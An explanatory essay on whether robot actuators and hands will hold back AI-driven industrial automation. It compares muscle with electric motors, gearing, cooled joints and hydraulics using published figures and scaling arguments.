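# Will actuators and robot dexterity limit AI-driven physical automation?

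## The bottleneck claim, and muscle as the standard of comparison

Forecasters disagree about whether robot bodies will hold back the automation of manual work once AI can do the thinking. Damon Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, "Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." The roboticist Jonathan Hurst, in Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* (August 2026), writes that "AI alone, or any software, won't bridge the gap" between what factory robots do well and what people do well.

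Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. Such an AI could also control robots, the robots could build more robots, and physical output could then double about every year. Output cannot grow that fast today because nobody can manufacture workers. If the robots turn out too weak or too clumsy to build more robots, growth will stay limited by the number of human workers. Hurst, who works at Agility Robotics, the maker of a humanoid called Digit, and holds equity in it, expects humanoids to spread widely, but not through software alone. *In good hands* (2024), a perspective article in the journal *Science*, makes the same point about hands, arguing that a brain cannot handle objects well without a body suited to the task.

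An actuator turns energy into motion or force. Electric motors, hydraulic cylinders and muscles are all actuators. A gripper is a simple robot hand, usually two parallel jaws or a suction cup. Industrial robots mostly use grippers rather than fingered hands, as Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A door hinge has one, the human arm has seven, and the hand has about 24. Dexterity is the ability to grasp, move and use varied objects reliably and at useful speed, including by adjusting to contact, and a hand with many joints may still have very little of it.

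### What "bottleneck" can mean

The word covers at least four claims, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

- A physical limit, which no design gets past. Strength grows with the cross-section of a limb and weight with its volume, so large machines are weaker for their weight than small ones. Hurst's illustration is that ants lift many times their own weight and elephants cannot jump.
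- A performance gap between people and the products now on sale. When Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) put to Hurst the question of whether Digit could handle any staircase or doorway, the answer was "Not reliably."
- A limit on how many robots industry can make and keep working. An excellent robot hand does little for the economy if factories turn out a few thousand a year and each wears out in months. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, against 570,000 robotic arms.
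- A delay. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling capable humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks writing six months later that even minimally dexterous humanoids were more than ten years from turning a profit.

A physical limit would cap what robots can ever do. A performance gap might or might not close with the next product. A shortage of robots matters most at the start, because compounding production eventually makes up for a small base. A delay postpones fast growth but doesn't necessarily make it slower once it begins. Binder grants that some delay is likely, but treats a few years as trivial next to the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. Showing that today's robot hands are clumsy therefore establishes a performance gap, but it takes more argument to establish a cap on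 growth, or even a long delay.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case that robot bodies will hold back an industrial explosion (very fast growth of physical output once machines build more machines without human labour) goes like this:

1. Present actuators and hands fall short in ways that no controller can make up.
2. The work that an expanding automated industry needs requires what is missing.
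3. The shortfall will last for years despite abundant AI research.
4. The forecasts of explosive growth assume that the shortfall is gone.

If all four hold, the forecasts are too fast or too early. All four are necessary, because otherwise better control might close the gap, the gap might not matter for the work in question, AI-driven research might remove it quickly, or the forecasters might already have allowed for it.

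The first premise is strong, because "no controller" includes controllers much better than any that exist. Jenny Read comes close to asserting it in *Robotic Dexterity* (2024), the founding document of a British government research programme on robot hands, where she writes that AI's effect on dexterity "will be limited without comparable advances in hardware." Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that the hardware is exceptional and that people who blame it are "making excuses." His evidence is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Existing machines do far more this way than they manage alone. Read argues, however, that human brains are unusually good at working around bad equipment. A robot that can fold a shirt only with a brilliant operator may still be poorly designed.

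The second premise depends largely on what the work is. The automated economy in Binder's calculation consists mostly of construction, machining and assembly, so whether robots can look after babies does not affect its growth. Binder adds that production demands dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. A robot need not grip a drill and pull its trigger if an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* uses a much higher standard, all the physical tasks that humans do, and concludes that present hardware cannot meet it. That is probably right, but it does not settle whether a narrower set of tasks would be enough for machines to reproduce themselves. A review of 125 papers by Fabisch and colleagues found that more complex hands can perform a wider range of tasks, though turning an object within the hand does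 not require a humanlike design. It remains unclear how wide a range industry needs, and how much of it a collection of specialised tools could cover.

The third premise depends on how much of hardware research is thinking. Inference Magazine argues that a very capable AI could propose materials and sensor layouts, but that someone would still have to build the hardware and see whether it survives a month of hard use. However, Quanta Magazine found no roboticist who thought a material breakthrough, such as replacing motors with artificial muscles, would be necessary. Hurst, despite his insistence on hardware, also expects the main actuators to remain electromagnetic. If they are right, robots need better engineering of a familiar kind, which usually takes less time than a discovery.

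The fourth premise may be the weakest, though it looks the safest. Inference Magazine complains that narratives of fast AI progress "abstract away" the difficulties of robotics. Some do, but Binder's calculation assumes no new technology. Binder claims that existing hardware is already sufficient, which amounts to denying the first two premises. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* instead begins with a stage in which AI directs human labourers, so that people do whatever robots cannot until robot factories take over.

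### How to measure an actuator

Comparisons with muscle are common in this dispute. *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological Grasp and Manipulation* (2017) listed muscle's power-to-weight ratio, efficiency, versatility and self-repair as properties that engineers had so far failed to match. Some of these can be measured, and a few quantities cover most of what matters.

Stress is force divided by the cross-sectional area that produces it, σ = F/A. One megapascal (MPa) is 100 newtons on each square centimetre, roughly the weight of a 10 kg mass. Strain is how much a muscle-like actuator shortens as a fraction of its length, ε = ΔL/L. Stress times strain is the most work that a unit volume of the actuator could do in one contraction.

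Specific power is an actuator's mechanical power per kilogram. Power is force times speed, so P/m = Fv/m, in watts per kilogram. Torque density is turning force per kilogram, τ/m, where the torque τ = Fr is the force multiplied by its distance r from the joint's axis. An actuator needs torque to hold a load but delivers mechanical power only when the load moves. An arm holding a suitcase motionless therefore delivers no mechanical power, even though its muscles tire.

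Bandwidth is the highest frequency at which an actuator can follow changing commands. Engineers usually define it as the frequency at which the amplitude of the motion falls to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its low-frequency value. Efficiency is work output divided by energy input, η = W/E.

### How muscle works

A muscle is a bundle of fibres, which shorten when filaments of two proteins inside them, actin and myosin, slide past each other. ATP, the molecule that powers most processes in cells, supplies the energy. Each filament pulls with a minute force, but filaments lying side by side add their forces together, so a muscle's strength depends on its cross-section. Its stroke and speed depend on its length, because contractile units joined end to end add their movements. This arrangement works at almost any scale. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on muscle mechanics put the maximum stress at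 about 2 kg per square centimetre, or 0.2 MPa, in mammals of widely different sizes, and the textbook chapter *Biological Actuators* notes that essentially the same tissue drives insects and large animals.

Muscles can only pull, so they work in opposing pairs, and tightening both muscles in a pair stiffens the joint. The nervous system can also activate only some of a muscle's fibres. In *Mobile Robots*, a 2007 review in *Science*, John Madden reports that a muscle can change its stiffness by a factor of five, which lets the same arm brace against a stuck door and give way when it catches a ball.

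A muscle exerts less force the faster it shortens. In 1938 the physiologist A. V. Hill described the relation between force F and shortening speed v as (F + a)(v + b) = (F₀ + a)b, where F₀ is the greatest force at a standstill and a and b are constants that depend on the muscle. Power is force times speed, so the muscle delivers none at a standstill or at its top speed, where its force falls to zero. With a typical value of a, about a quarter of F₀, power peaks at roughly 31% of top speed, where force is also about 31% of F₀. Peak power is therefore only around a tenth of the product of the muscle's greatest force and top speed.

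Figures for watts per kilogram leave out several of muscle's advantages. Blood brings muscle fuel and oxygen and removes heat and waste. *Biological Actuators* credits this built-in cooling for muscle's ability to work hard over long periods. By Madden's figures, body fat burned with oxygen from the air yields 15 megajoules of usable energy per kilogram, 30 times what a 2007 lithium-ion battery held. Muscle also repairs itself after injury and grows with use, and heart muscle contracts more than a billion times in a lifetime.

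### Why the published figures disagree

Published values for muscle's specific power differ by a factor of ten. Madden gives about 100 W/kg for continuous work and 300 W/kg at peak for fast-twitch fibres. *Low Voltage Electrohydraulic Actuators for Untethered Robotics* (Gravert, Varini and colleagues, 2023) gives 50 W/kg as typical and 284 W/kg as the maximum. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (Riener, Rabezzana and Zimmermann, 2023) gives 50 W/kg sustained for the human biceps, with peaks of 100 to 400 W/kg. The *Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage* gives 40 to 100 W/kg without separating peak from sustained output. A figure of about 500 W/kg is also quoted.

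Most of the spread comes from mixing figures for short bursts with figures for sustained work. According to Riener and colleagues, a muscle can sustain only 30 to 40% of its peak force or power, and often less. Muscle type also matters, because fast-twitch fibres produce more power than slow, oxygen-burning ones. The averaging period matters too, because a muscle that produces 100 W/kg while it shortens averages 50 W/kg over a full cycle if it spends half that cycle being stretched back.

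Hill's relation allows a rough check on the peak figures. Rothemund, Kellaris and colleagues (2020), in *HASEL Artificial Muscles for a New Generation of Lifelike Robots*, take a stress of 0.35 MPa and a strain rate of 500% per second as benchmarks for mammalian muscle. Multiplying the two and dividing by muscle's density, about 1,060 kg per cubic metre, gives 1,650 W/kg. Hill's relation puts peak power at about a tenth of that, or 165 W/kg. A peak of 300 W/kg would require fibres that shorten nearly twice as fast, which is plausible for fast muscle. A peak of 500 W/kg would require fibres about three times as fast, so that figure can only describe a short burst from exceptional tissue and is a poor guide to the sustained output of a human arm.

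The following set is reasonable for comparing muscle with machines.

| Measure | Formula | Sustained or typical | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | F/A | 0.1 MPa | 0.35 MPa |
| Strain | ΔL/L | 20% | 40% |
| Specific power | Fv/m | 50 W/kg | 300 W/kg |
| Work in one contraction | W/m | n/a | 40 J/kg |
| Torque density (estimate) | Fr/m | 10–20 N·m/kg | 30–65 N·m/kg |
| Bandwidth for full strokes (estimate) | frequency at which motion falls to 71% | n/a | about 8 Hz |
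| Efficiency | W/E | 40% | n/a |

The table's figures for stress, sustained power and efficiency come from Riener and colleagues. The strain figures combine Madden's typical value of 20% with the 40% used by Rothemund and colleagues, who are also the source for work per contraction. Madden's figure for sustained power is twice the one in the table. Using the lower figure makes machines look better relative to muscle, so a motor that exceeds it by less than a factor of two has not clearly beaten muscle.

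Muscle pulls in a straight line and produces torque only when attached to a bone, so its torque figures have to be derived. To swing a joint through an angle θ, a muscle of length L with lever arm r must shorten by rθ. It can shorten by at most εL, where ε is the maximum strain, so r is at most εL/θ. Torque per kilogram is therefore at most σε/(ρθ), where σ is the stress and ρ is the density. For a swing of two radians (about 115 degrees), a stress of 0.35 MPa gives 33 N·m/kg at 20% strain and 66 N·m/kg at 40%. The sustained stress gives a little under a third of those values. Real joints vary widely, since a muscle that has to move a joint only slightly can have a longer lever arm and more torque.

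The bandwidth is also an estimate. A muscle that cycles smoothly through a 20% strain reaches its top speed of 500% per second at about 8 cycles per second, though smaller movements can cycle faster. Nerves add a lag. Read puts some reflexes at 25 milliseconds, whereas robot controllers typically respond in 1 millisecond. Human dexterity evidently doesn't come from fast signalling, although springy flesh and tendon react to a bump before any signal arrives.

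Muscle's efficiency depends on which energy conversions are counted. Madden's 45% is for converting ATP to mechanical work, and the body loses more energy when it makes ATP from food. *Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage* gives 45 to 75%, well above the figures in the other sources.

Comparisons between muscle and machines also depend on which parts are counted. The mass of a muscle leaves out the heart, lungs and gut that supply it. Figures for machines commonly leave out batteries, pumps, gearboxes and cooling, and Riener and colleagues think that counting these would probably shift the comparison in muscle's favour. With such parts left out, they find that motors and hydraulics already beat muscle on force and power for their size or weight, yet humanoid robots are still "far from matching the dexterity and versatility of human beings."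 This counts against blaming the clumsiness of robots simply on a shortage of power per kilogram. A better argument is that no artificial muscle matches natural muscle on every measure at once, which Rothemund and colleagues call a grand challenge. That is true, but it is less clear that a robot needs to match muscle on all of them at once.

### Lifting ten kilograms

Suppose an arm raises a 10 kg load by half a metre in one second. The work is mgh = 10 × 9.81 × 0.5, or 49 joules, so the average power is 49 watts. Because the load has to speed up and slow down, the power briefly reaches about 80 watts if the motion is smooth. The arm's own weight would add a little.

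At the sustained 50 W/kg this takes about 1 kg of muscle. Dividing the average power by the peak of 300 W/kg gives 160 grams, which is too little because each muscle contracts only once in a single lift, and one contraction yields at most 40 joules per kilogram. The lift's 49 joules therefore require about 1.2 kg of muscle, however powerful the fibres are. In a person that mass is spread over the upper arm, shoulder and back. At 40% efficiency the muscles use about 120 joules of chemical energy for the lift, about 74 of which become heat that the blood removes.

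If the arm stops with the elbow at a right angle and the load 30 cm from the joint, the mechanical power drops to zero, but the elbow must still supply 29 N·m. A muscle that pulls 4 cm from the joint's axis must exert about 740 newtons to produce that torque. This requires a muscle cross-section of 21 square centimetres at peak stress. At the stress muscle can sustain, it requires 74, far more than the muscles that bend a human elbow have. So the arm can hold the load only briefly before it starts to shake.

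## Electric motors and gears against muscle

An electric motor also struggles to hold ten kilograms at a bent elbow, because a motor that pushes without moving turns all its electricity into heat. Most robot joints use brushless motors. The fixed part of such a motor, the stator, carries coils of copper wire, and the turning part, the rotor, carries permanent magnets. A thin air gap separates the two. Torque arises like this:

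1. A controller sends current through some of the coils.
2. A wire of length l carrying current I through a magnetic field B feels a sideways force F = BIl, and the magnets feel an equal force the other way.
3. That force acts at the radius r of the air gap, so each wire contributes a torque Fr.
4. As the rotor turns, the controller switches the current to the next coils, so that the push always points the same way round.

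Torque is therefore proportional to current. The heat lost in the windings is I²R, where R is their resistance, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. Engineers describe this relationship with the motor constant, K = τ/√P, where τ is the torque and P is the heat. Urs, Enninful Adu and colleagues (2022), in *Alternative metrics to select motors for Quasi-Direct Drive actuators*, measured 0.12 newton-metres per square root of a watt for the RI50, a 193-gram motor made for robots. At that value, exerting half a newton-metre of torque produces 17 watts of heat and exerting one newton-metre produces 69, whether or not the rotor moves.

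The windings warm up until they lose heat as fast as they produce it. In still air, a motor's surface loses perhaps 10 to 20 watts per square metre for each degree above its surroundings, and two to four times as much in a decent airflow, according to the author's comment on the blog post *Electric motor scaling laws and inertia in robot actuators*. Copper's resistance also rises by about 0.4% per degree, so the same current produces more heat as the windings warm. A motor therefore has a continuous torque that it can hold indefinitely and a higher peak torque that it can hold only until the windings get too hot. The motor datasheet used in *Multimodal Hydrostatic Actuators for Wearable Robots* (2022) puts the peak at twice the continuous torque. Muscle is no better in this respect. People avoid the problem by standing with their legs nearly straight, and Hurst of Agility Robotics expects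 humanoids to do the same.

The blog post derives an upper limit on motor performance from the physics of a conductor in a magnetic field. Force divided by the square root of the product of mass and heat output cannot exceed B√(σ/ρ), where B is the field strength, σ is the metal's electrical conductivity and ρ is its density. For copper in a field of one tesla, this limit is 82 newtons per root kilogram-watt. Motors in one commercial range, weighing from 16 grams to about a kilogram, reach between 7 and 15. Much of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the limit counts only the copper and a real motor also needs magnets and iron. The post mentions designs that are not bound by this limit, such as transverse-flux motors, though these have other problems.

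### Why motors need gears

The RI50 produces 2.6 N·m of torque per kilogram while giving off 17 watts of heat, whereas muscle can sustain 10 to 20 N·m per kilogram. By the same blogger's rule of thumb, the magnetic force on a rotor is generally at most 10 to 20 pounds per square inch of its surface (0.07 to 0.14 MPa). That is close to the stress muscle can sustain, but a motor produces it only at the air gap, while muscle pulls with its whole cross-section. A motor compensates by turning faster, and gears convert that speed into torque. With a gear ratio of N, the joint gets N times the motor's torque at 1/N of its speed.

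The ten-kilogram load needs 29 N·m at the elbow. Through a 6:1 gear, the RI50 would have to produce 4.8 N·m and about 1,600 watts of heat, roughly the output of a fan heater from a motor lighter than an apple. Through a 100:1 gear it would have to produce 0.29 N·m and 6 watts. (Both figures ignore friction.)

Gears increase torque but add weight and friction. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (Colmenares, Kania and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for a motor of about one gram, meant for flapping-wing robots. Without gears, the motor delivers 263 W/kg but only 0.29 N·m/kg. A 25:1 plastic gearbox raises the torque density twelvefold but halves the specific power, because 40% of the power is lost to friction and the gears add weight. A metal gearbox loses only 22%, but it is so heavy that specific power drops to 76 W/kg.

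A second problem with friction is that it makes force harder to sense. A controller can estimate the force at a robot's hand from the current in its motors, but only if friction in the gears doesn't absorb that force before it reaches the motors. Gears also have backlash, a small gap between the teeth that the motor must cross whenever the load changes direction. Friction and backlash matter little when a robot is welding car bodies, but they matter a lot when it has to feel whether a bolt has caught its thread.

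### Reflected inertia

If a joint accelerates at a rate α, the rotor driving it through gears of ratio N has to accelerate at Nα. A rotor of inertia J needs a torque of JNα to do this, and the gears multiply that torque by N at the joint. The rotor therefore resists the joint's acceleration as if its inertia were N²J, which is called its reflected inertia.

A rotor with an inertia of 0.00001 kg m², slightly more than the 0.000009 that Urs and colleagues measured for the RI50, adds 0.1 kg m² at the joint through a 100:1 gear but only 0.00036 through a 6:1 gear. A human forearm and hand have an inertia of about 0.08 kg m² around the elbow, treated as a uniform rod weighing 1.6 kg and 38 cm long. The true value is probably a bit lower, since forearms taper. A rotor weighing 34 grams is therefore harder to accelerate through a 100:1 gear than the whole forearm and hand, while through a 6:1 gear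 it would add only about half a percent to their inertia.

This is also why collisions break gears. Suppose the elbow is turning at 5 radians per second, which moves the fingertips at nearly 2 metres per second, and the hand hits a table. With a 100:1 gearbox, the rotor is spinning at about 4,800 revolutions per minute and has 1.25 joules of kinetic energy, more than the forearm has. The gear teeth have to stop it in a few thousandths of a second. With a 6:1 gearbox, the rotor has less than a hundredth of a joule.

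However, the example makes low ratios look better than they are, because the 6:1 joint also has only 6% of the torque. *Electric motor scaling laws and inertia in robot actuators* compares gear ratios at the same torque and heat. For motors of similar build, rotor inertia scales as J ∝ mr² and torque as τ ∝ r√(mP), where m is mass, r is radius and P is heat, so τ ∝ √(JP). With a gear ratio of N, the torque at the joint is τ_out = Nτ, and the reflected inertia is N²J ∝ τ_out²/P, which doesn't depend on the gear ratio. A 6:1 joint that matched the 100:1 joint's torque and heat would need a motor with 278 times the rotor inertia, which would bring the reflected inertia back to 0.1 kg m². In the commercial range that the post examines, reflected inertia at a given torque and heat varies by a factor of only about 1.5, although the motors' masses and gear ratios vary about a hundredfold.

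The algebra assumes weightless, frictionless gears, and some motors are better than others. For the same torque and heat, the RI50 has 3.4 times less inertia than the U8, a motor common in legged robots. Still, the result means that designers who want low inertia at the joint should look for good magnets and ways to tolerate or remove heat. A low gear ratio mostly gives low friction and sturdier gears, but it requires a heavier motor.

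### Drives and what they trade away

A harmonic drive provides a large gear reduction in one flat stage. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses it against a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth. This gives ratios from about 50:1 to 160:1 with almost no backlash, which is why precise robot arms use harmonic drives. However, they lose energy to friction and tolerate shocks poorly. *Investigations of a Robotic Testbed with Viscoelastic Liquid Cooled Actuators* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2017) cites a manufacturer's catalogue in which efficiency can be as low as 25% and passes 80% only with the right speed, temperature, ratio and lubricant.

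Screws turn rotation into a straight push or pull, whereas a muscle can only pull. If a screw advances 5 mm per turn and pushes on a lever 4 cm from the joint, it acts like a gear ratio of about 50. Screws therefore have reflected inertia, as gears do. Ball screws, in which steel balls roll between screw and nut, carry about 15,000 newtons per kilogram according to *Multimodal Hydrostatic Actuators for Wearable Robots*, and Kim and colleagues' ball-screw joint was consistently more than 80% efficient. A planetary roller screw replaces the balls with threaded rollers, which touch the screw at many more points and so withstand heavier loads and harder impacts in the same space. It needs very precise grinding, which makes it expensive and hard to get in quantity.

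A series elastic actuator has a spring between the gears and the load. The spring absorbs the first shock of a collision, and its stretch is proportional to the force on it, so a cheap position sensor can measure force. But the spring also makes the joint hard to position exactly and slower to respond. Muscles have the same trade-off because their tendons are springy. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce it by making the spring from hard polyurethane instead of steel, since rubbery materials damp their own oscillations. They report force control up to 70 Hz, whereas an earlier urethane design became unstable above 2 Hz. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Compliant Actuators That Mimic Biological Muscle Performance*, combined a motor, gears, a spring and tendons in muscle-shaped units, the best of which reached 112 W/kg. An arm built from such units lifted dumbbells and played table tennis.

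"Quasi-direct" drives instead keep the gear ratio below about 10. A person can push such a joint backwards by hand, and the motor current gives a fair estimate of the contact force. Fabisch and colleagues list this as a current trend in robot hands as well as legs, including one experimental hand with no gearing. The drawbacks are heat and weight, as in the elbow example. A quasi-direct arm that has to hold ten kilograms needs much bigger motors than the RI50.

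Hurst of Agility Robotics favours a fifth type, the rolling-contact cycloid, for knees and elbows. In a cycloidal drive, an off-centre disc with rounded lobes rolls around inside a ring of pins, which keeps friction and wear low. For fingers, Hurst predicts high gear ratios, springs and tendons that wear out and need replacing.

### Why small motors are weak

A scaling law explains this. It describes a motor whose lengths all shrink in proportion to a size L, while its windings reach the same temperature as before.

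A motor of length L sheds heat through its surface, so the heat it can shed scales as L². The windings produce heat in proportion to their volume and to the square of the current density j (current per unit of wire cross-section), or j²L³. Setting the two equal gives j ∝ L^(−1/2), so a smaller motor can safely run a denser current. The force on the windings scales as current density times volume, jL³ ∝ L^2.5, and torque scales as force times radius, L^3.5. Since mass scales as L³, torque per kilogram scales as L^0.5, and a motor a tenth as long has less than a third of the torque per kilogram.

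Muscle, by contrast, is usually assumed to produce the same torque per kilogram at any size. Its force scales with its cross-section, L², and its lever arm with L, so its torque scales with L³, as its mass does. *The Energy of Muscle Contraction. III. Kinetic Energy During Cyclic Contractions* points out that nobody has directly tested whether work per kilogram stays the same across sizes.

Motors small enough for fingers need more gearing to match muscle. At a tenth of the size, the gear ratio must be 3.2 times as high. Rotor inertia scales with length as L⁵ and the square of the extra gearing as 1/L, so the rotor inertia reflected through the gears scales as L⁴. The finger's own inertia scales as L⁵, so at a tenth of the size, the ratio of reflected inertia to finger inertia is ten times what it is at full size. Gear strength scales down fairly well, though clearances and friction are harder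 to shrink. According to *Design, Manufacturing, Tribology, and Performance of Microgears and Microgear Trains* (2026), tooth strength falls with the square of size, which leaves the torque a gear can carry per kilogram unchanged.

The weakness of small motors is less of a problem for small walking robots than for robot fingers. In *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots*, Oke, Carter and colleagues (2026) simulated two simple walking machines at leg lengths from 2 cm to 1.2 m and found that the torque needed to keep walking is proportional to body mass times leg length. A walker a tenth of the size therefore needs a tenth as much torque per kilogram, while its motors still supply nearly a third as much. Fingers don't benefit in the same way, because a smaller finger must still turn a jar lid of the same size. One solution is to move the motors into the forearm, where there is room for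 larger ones. The strongest muscles that work the human hand are also in the forearm.

At very small sizes, motors that use electric fields have the advantage over those that use magnetic fields, because their performance scales with the area of the gap rather than with volume. *Electric-Field Induction Motor with Discrete Circuit Elements and Improved Rotor Dynamics* (2026) notes that all biological motors use electric fields, across gaps a few nanometres wide.

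### Do real motors follow the rule?

Marden and Allen (2002), in *Molecules, muscles, and machines*, compiled the maximum forces produced by motors ranging from single molecules to rockets. They found that the maximum force of muscles, winches and linear actuators is proportional to their cross-section, and so to mass to the power 2/3. They also found that electric motors, piston engines, jets and flying animals produce a maximum force averaging 57 newtons per kilogram at every size, with a standard deviation of 14.

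This matches the scaling argument's assumption for muscle. For electric motors, the argument implies that force is proportional to L^2.5, or mass to the power 0.83, whereas Marden and Allen found a power of 1. If their force is comparable with torque divided by the rotor's radius, torque per kilogram falls in direct proportion to length rather than to its square root, and a motor a tenth of the length loses nine-tenths of its torque per kilogram. Their data therefore support the conclusion that smaller motors produce less torque per kilogram, and suggest that the scaling argument understates the loss.

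The two patterns also show how much gears must multiply an electric motor's force for it to match muscle. *The force has limits* (Hess, Katira and Rodriguez, 2024) puts the first pattern at roughly 1,000 newtons for one kilogram of muscle. By that rule, muscle exerts about 18 times as much force as an electric motor when each weighs one kilogram, and about 80 times as much when each weighs ten grams.

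However, I would not rely on any single exponent, because a fit across birds, jets and engines is only a rough guide to choosing a finger motor.

Oke and colleagues list published exponents for torque against size that run from 3.5 to 5 in theory and from 3 to 5 in measurements. An exponent of 3 would mean that small motors produce as much torque per kilogram as large ones. Motors sold for robots fall in the middle of the measured range. *Pinto* (2024), which describes a small jumping robot, cites a catalogue study in which torque per kilogram rises with gap radius to the power 0.8, so it falls somewhat faster as motors shrink than the square root would predict.

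The argument also assumes that heat sets the limit. An older theory is that metal fatigue sets it, which would explain why such different machines share the same limit. Sohal, Rodriguez and Hess (2024), in *Investigating Fatigue as a Limiting Factor in Electric Servo Motors*, loaded small servo motors until they stalled, at 6.1 kg, and found no mechanical damage. This small student project is not conclusive, but heat remains the better explanation for electric motors, and the success of liquid cooling also supports it.

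### How one study can favour motors and another muscle

Colmenares and colleagues compared the actuators of four small robots with the muscles of hummingbirds and insects, including cockroaches, and found that the actuators' specific power was on average 340% higher. Fabisch and colleagues' survey of hands gives 100 W/kg for electric motors and 500 W/kg for muscle. Taken at face value, the two papers' ratios of actuator to muscle power differ by a factor of about twenty.

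The comparisons disagree partly because their muscle figures differ. The survey's 500 W/kg describes a short burst at best, while the animals in the other comparison produced between about 20 and 309 W/kg in steady running or hovering. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the robot figures. Colmenares and colleagues warn that their comparison "produces misleading results", because the robot figures leave out transmissions and steering actuators, whereas muscle also does the work of a battery and electronics. Two of the four robots drew their power through a cable. The robot figures are also peaks that the motors can sustain only briefly.

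Small motors can also spin faster, because the speed at which a rotor would fly apart scales as 1/L. The extra speed can make up for their low torque in power output, so a one-gram motor can produce 263 W/kg with almost no torque.

The study's own robot reached 974 W/kg, but its geared motor produced only 127 W/kg without the spring that bounces the wing back and forth. The published voltage and current imply that the motor drew about 1.04 watts, while 974 W/kg would mean an output of 1.28 watts. A motor can't put out more power than it draws, so the higher figure apparently counts energy that the spring stores and returns on every stroke. The spring is useful for flapping a wing, but the 974 W/kg figure is a poor guide to how fast the same motor could lift a weight.

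A comparison by task avoids most of these problems. *Outperforming hummingbirds' load-lifting capability with a lightweight hummingbird-like flapping-wing mechanism* compares a robot design that could lift 10.2 grams with a hummingbird that can lift 10.0 grams. The robot's two motors weigh 3.28 grams, and the bird's flight muscles weigh 0.63 grams. At that size, the motors weigh about five times as much as muscle for nearly the same lift, and the robot does not yet have any means of steering.

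### What a whole joint delivers

Arm-sized and leg-sized joints do much better. Makers of current humanoids tend to advertise peak torque, and there are few measurements of continuous output for a complete joint, including its gears and electronics. Kim and colleagues' liquid-cooled joint is older but unusually well documented. It weighs 1.7 kg and contains a 120-watt commercial motor, a ball screw and a polyurethane spring. The pump, radiator and reservoir add about 1 kg.

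| Actuator | Sustained power (W/kg) | Peak power (W/kg) | Sustained torque (N·m/kg) | Peak torque (N·m/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 50 | 300 | 10–20 | 30–65 |
| Liquid-cooled joint, without cooling kit | 216 | 650 | 20 | 107 |
| Liquid-cooled joint, with cooling kit | 136 | 408 | 13 | 67 |
| One-gram motor, bare | n/a | 263 | n/a | 0.29 |
| One-gram motor, plastic gears | n/a | 127 | n/a | 3.45 |

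The power figures for the cooled joint are design values. The sustained torque is estimated from a test in which the joint held 860 newtons for five minutes, using a 4 cm lever arm inferred from its peak force and torque. The windings stayed below 115 °C, against a limit of 155 °C, so the joint could have held somewhat more. Air-cooled joints can also reach high peak torque for their weight. Kim and colleagues quote a theoretical 129 N·m/kg for the harmonic-drive knee of LOLA, a German humanoid, though its builders had not confirmed it experimentally.

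With its cooling equipment included, the joint has nearly three times the sustained power per kilogram of muscle and about the same sustained torque. If electronics and a share of the battery doubled the mass again, sustained power would fall to 68 W/kg, roughly the same as muscle. The claim that motors are too weak therefore looks wrong for large joints, but it is much more plausible for motors small enough to fit inside a finger.

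### Cooling and better motors

Liquid cooling increases the torque a motor can sustain without overheating. Kim and colleagues calculated that it would let their motor carry 3.59 times its normal continuous current, and so produce 3.59 times the torque. A test leg with two liquid-cooled joints lifted 32.5 kg, about three times its own weight, while the motors stayed below 80 °C. They also cite a doubling of sustained power when cooling was added to an ordinary motor, and a sixfold gain in torque density in motors designed for cooling.

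The extra torque takes 3.59 times the current, which produces 13 times the heat, and all of that energy comes from the battery. But it also lets the designer cut the gear ratio by a factor of 3.59, which cuts the reflected inertia by a factor of 13. A cooled robot can therefore be gentler as well as stronger, and gentleness may matter more for handling things. The cooling system adds pumps and hoses that can leak, whereas blood cools muscle without a separate radiator.

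Motor research in 2026 looks more incremental. *Comparative Analysis of High-Torque-Density Permanent Magnet Motors*, published in June, looks for the humanoid motor shape that gives the most torque per kilogram for a fixed amount of heat in the copper. One gain comes from thinning the rotor's iron ring, but only to 1 mm, because a thinner ring is hard to machine.

Hurst of Agility Robotics is more optimistic and expects "much higher torque for a given motor mass" from better magnetic materials, better computer models and new layouts. One such layout is the axial-flux motor now going into cars, in which the rotor and stator face each other like two plates. *Electric motor scaling laws and inertia in robot actuators* is sceptical about the new layouts, and estimates that one axial-flux motor scores 13.9 on the measure of force for mass and heat described earlier, within the 11 to 15 typical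 of conventional motors. The axial-flux design saves some iron, which reduces weight. But if that estimate is typical, rearranging the same copper and magnets will not produce a motor several times stronger, and larger gains will have to come from better materials or better cooling.

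## Hydraulic, pneumatic and artificial-muscle actuators

Besides redesigning the electric motor, engineers can make a joint stronger by using a different kind of actuator. Hydraulic and pneumatic actuators can push a piston with pressurised fluid, and some artificial muscles use materials that shorten when they get hot or when a voltage squeezes them. Most of these actuators produce force in proportion to their cross-section, as muscle does, so they don't lose torque per kilogram when they shrink to the size of a finger. Several can also hold a load while using almost no power.

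### Hydraulics

In a hydraulic joint, a pump pressurises oil or water, and a valve lets the fluid into one side of a cylinder and out of the other. The piston pushes with a force F = pA, where p is the pressure difference across it and A is its area. Power is pressure times flow, P = pQ.

Hydraulics in heavy machines typically run at about 20 MPa, nearly 60 times the peak stress of muscle. Holding ten kilograms at a bent elbow takes 21 square centimetres of muscle at peak stress. With the same lever arm, a piston at 20 MPa needs 0.37 square centimetres, about the cross-section of a pencil. Once the valve closes, the trapped fluid holds the load without power, whereas a motor holding the same load heats up and a muscle tires.

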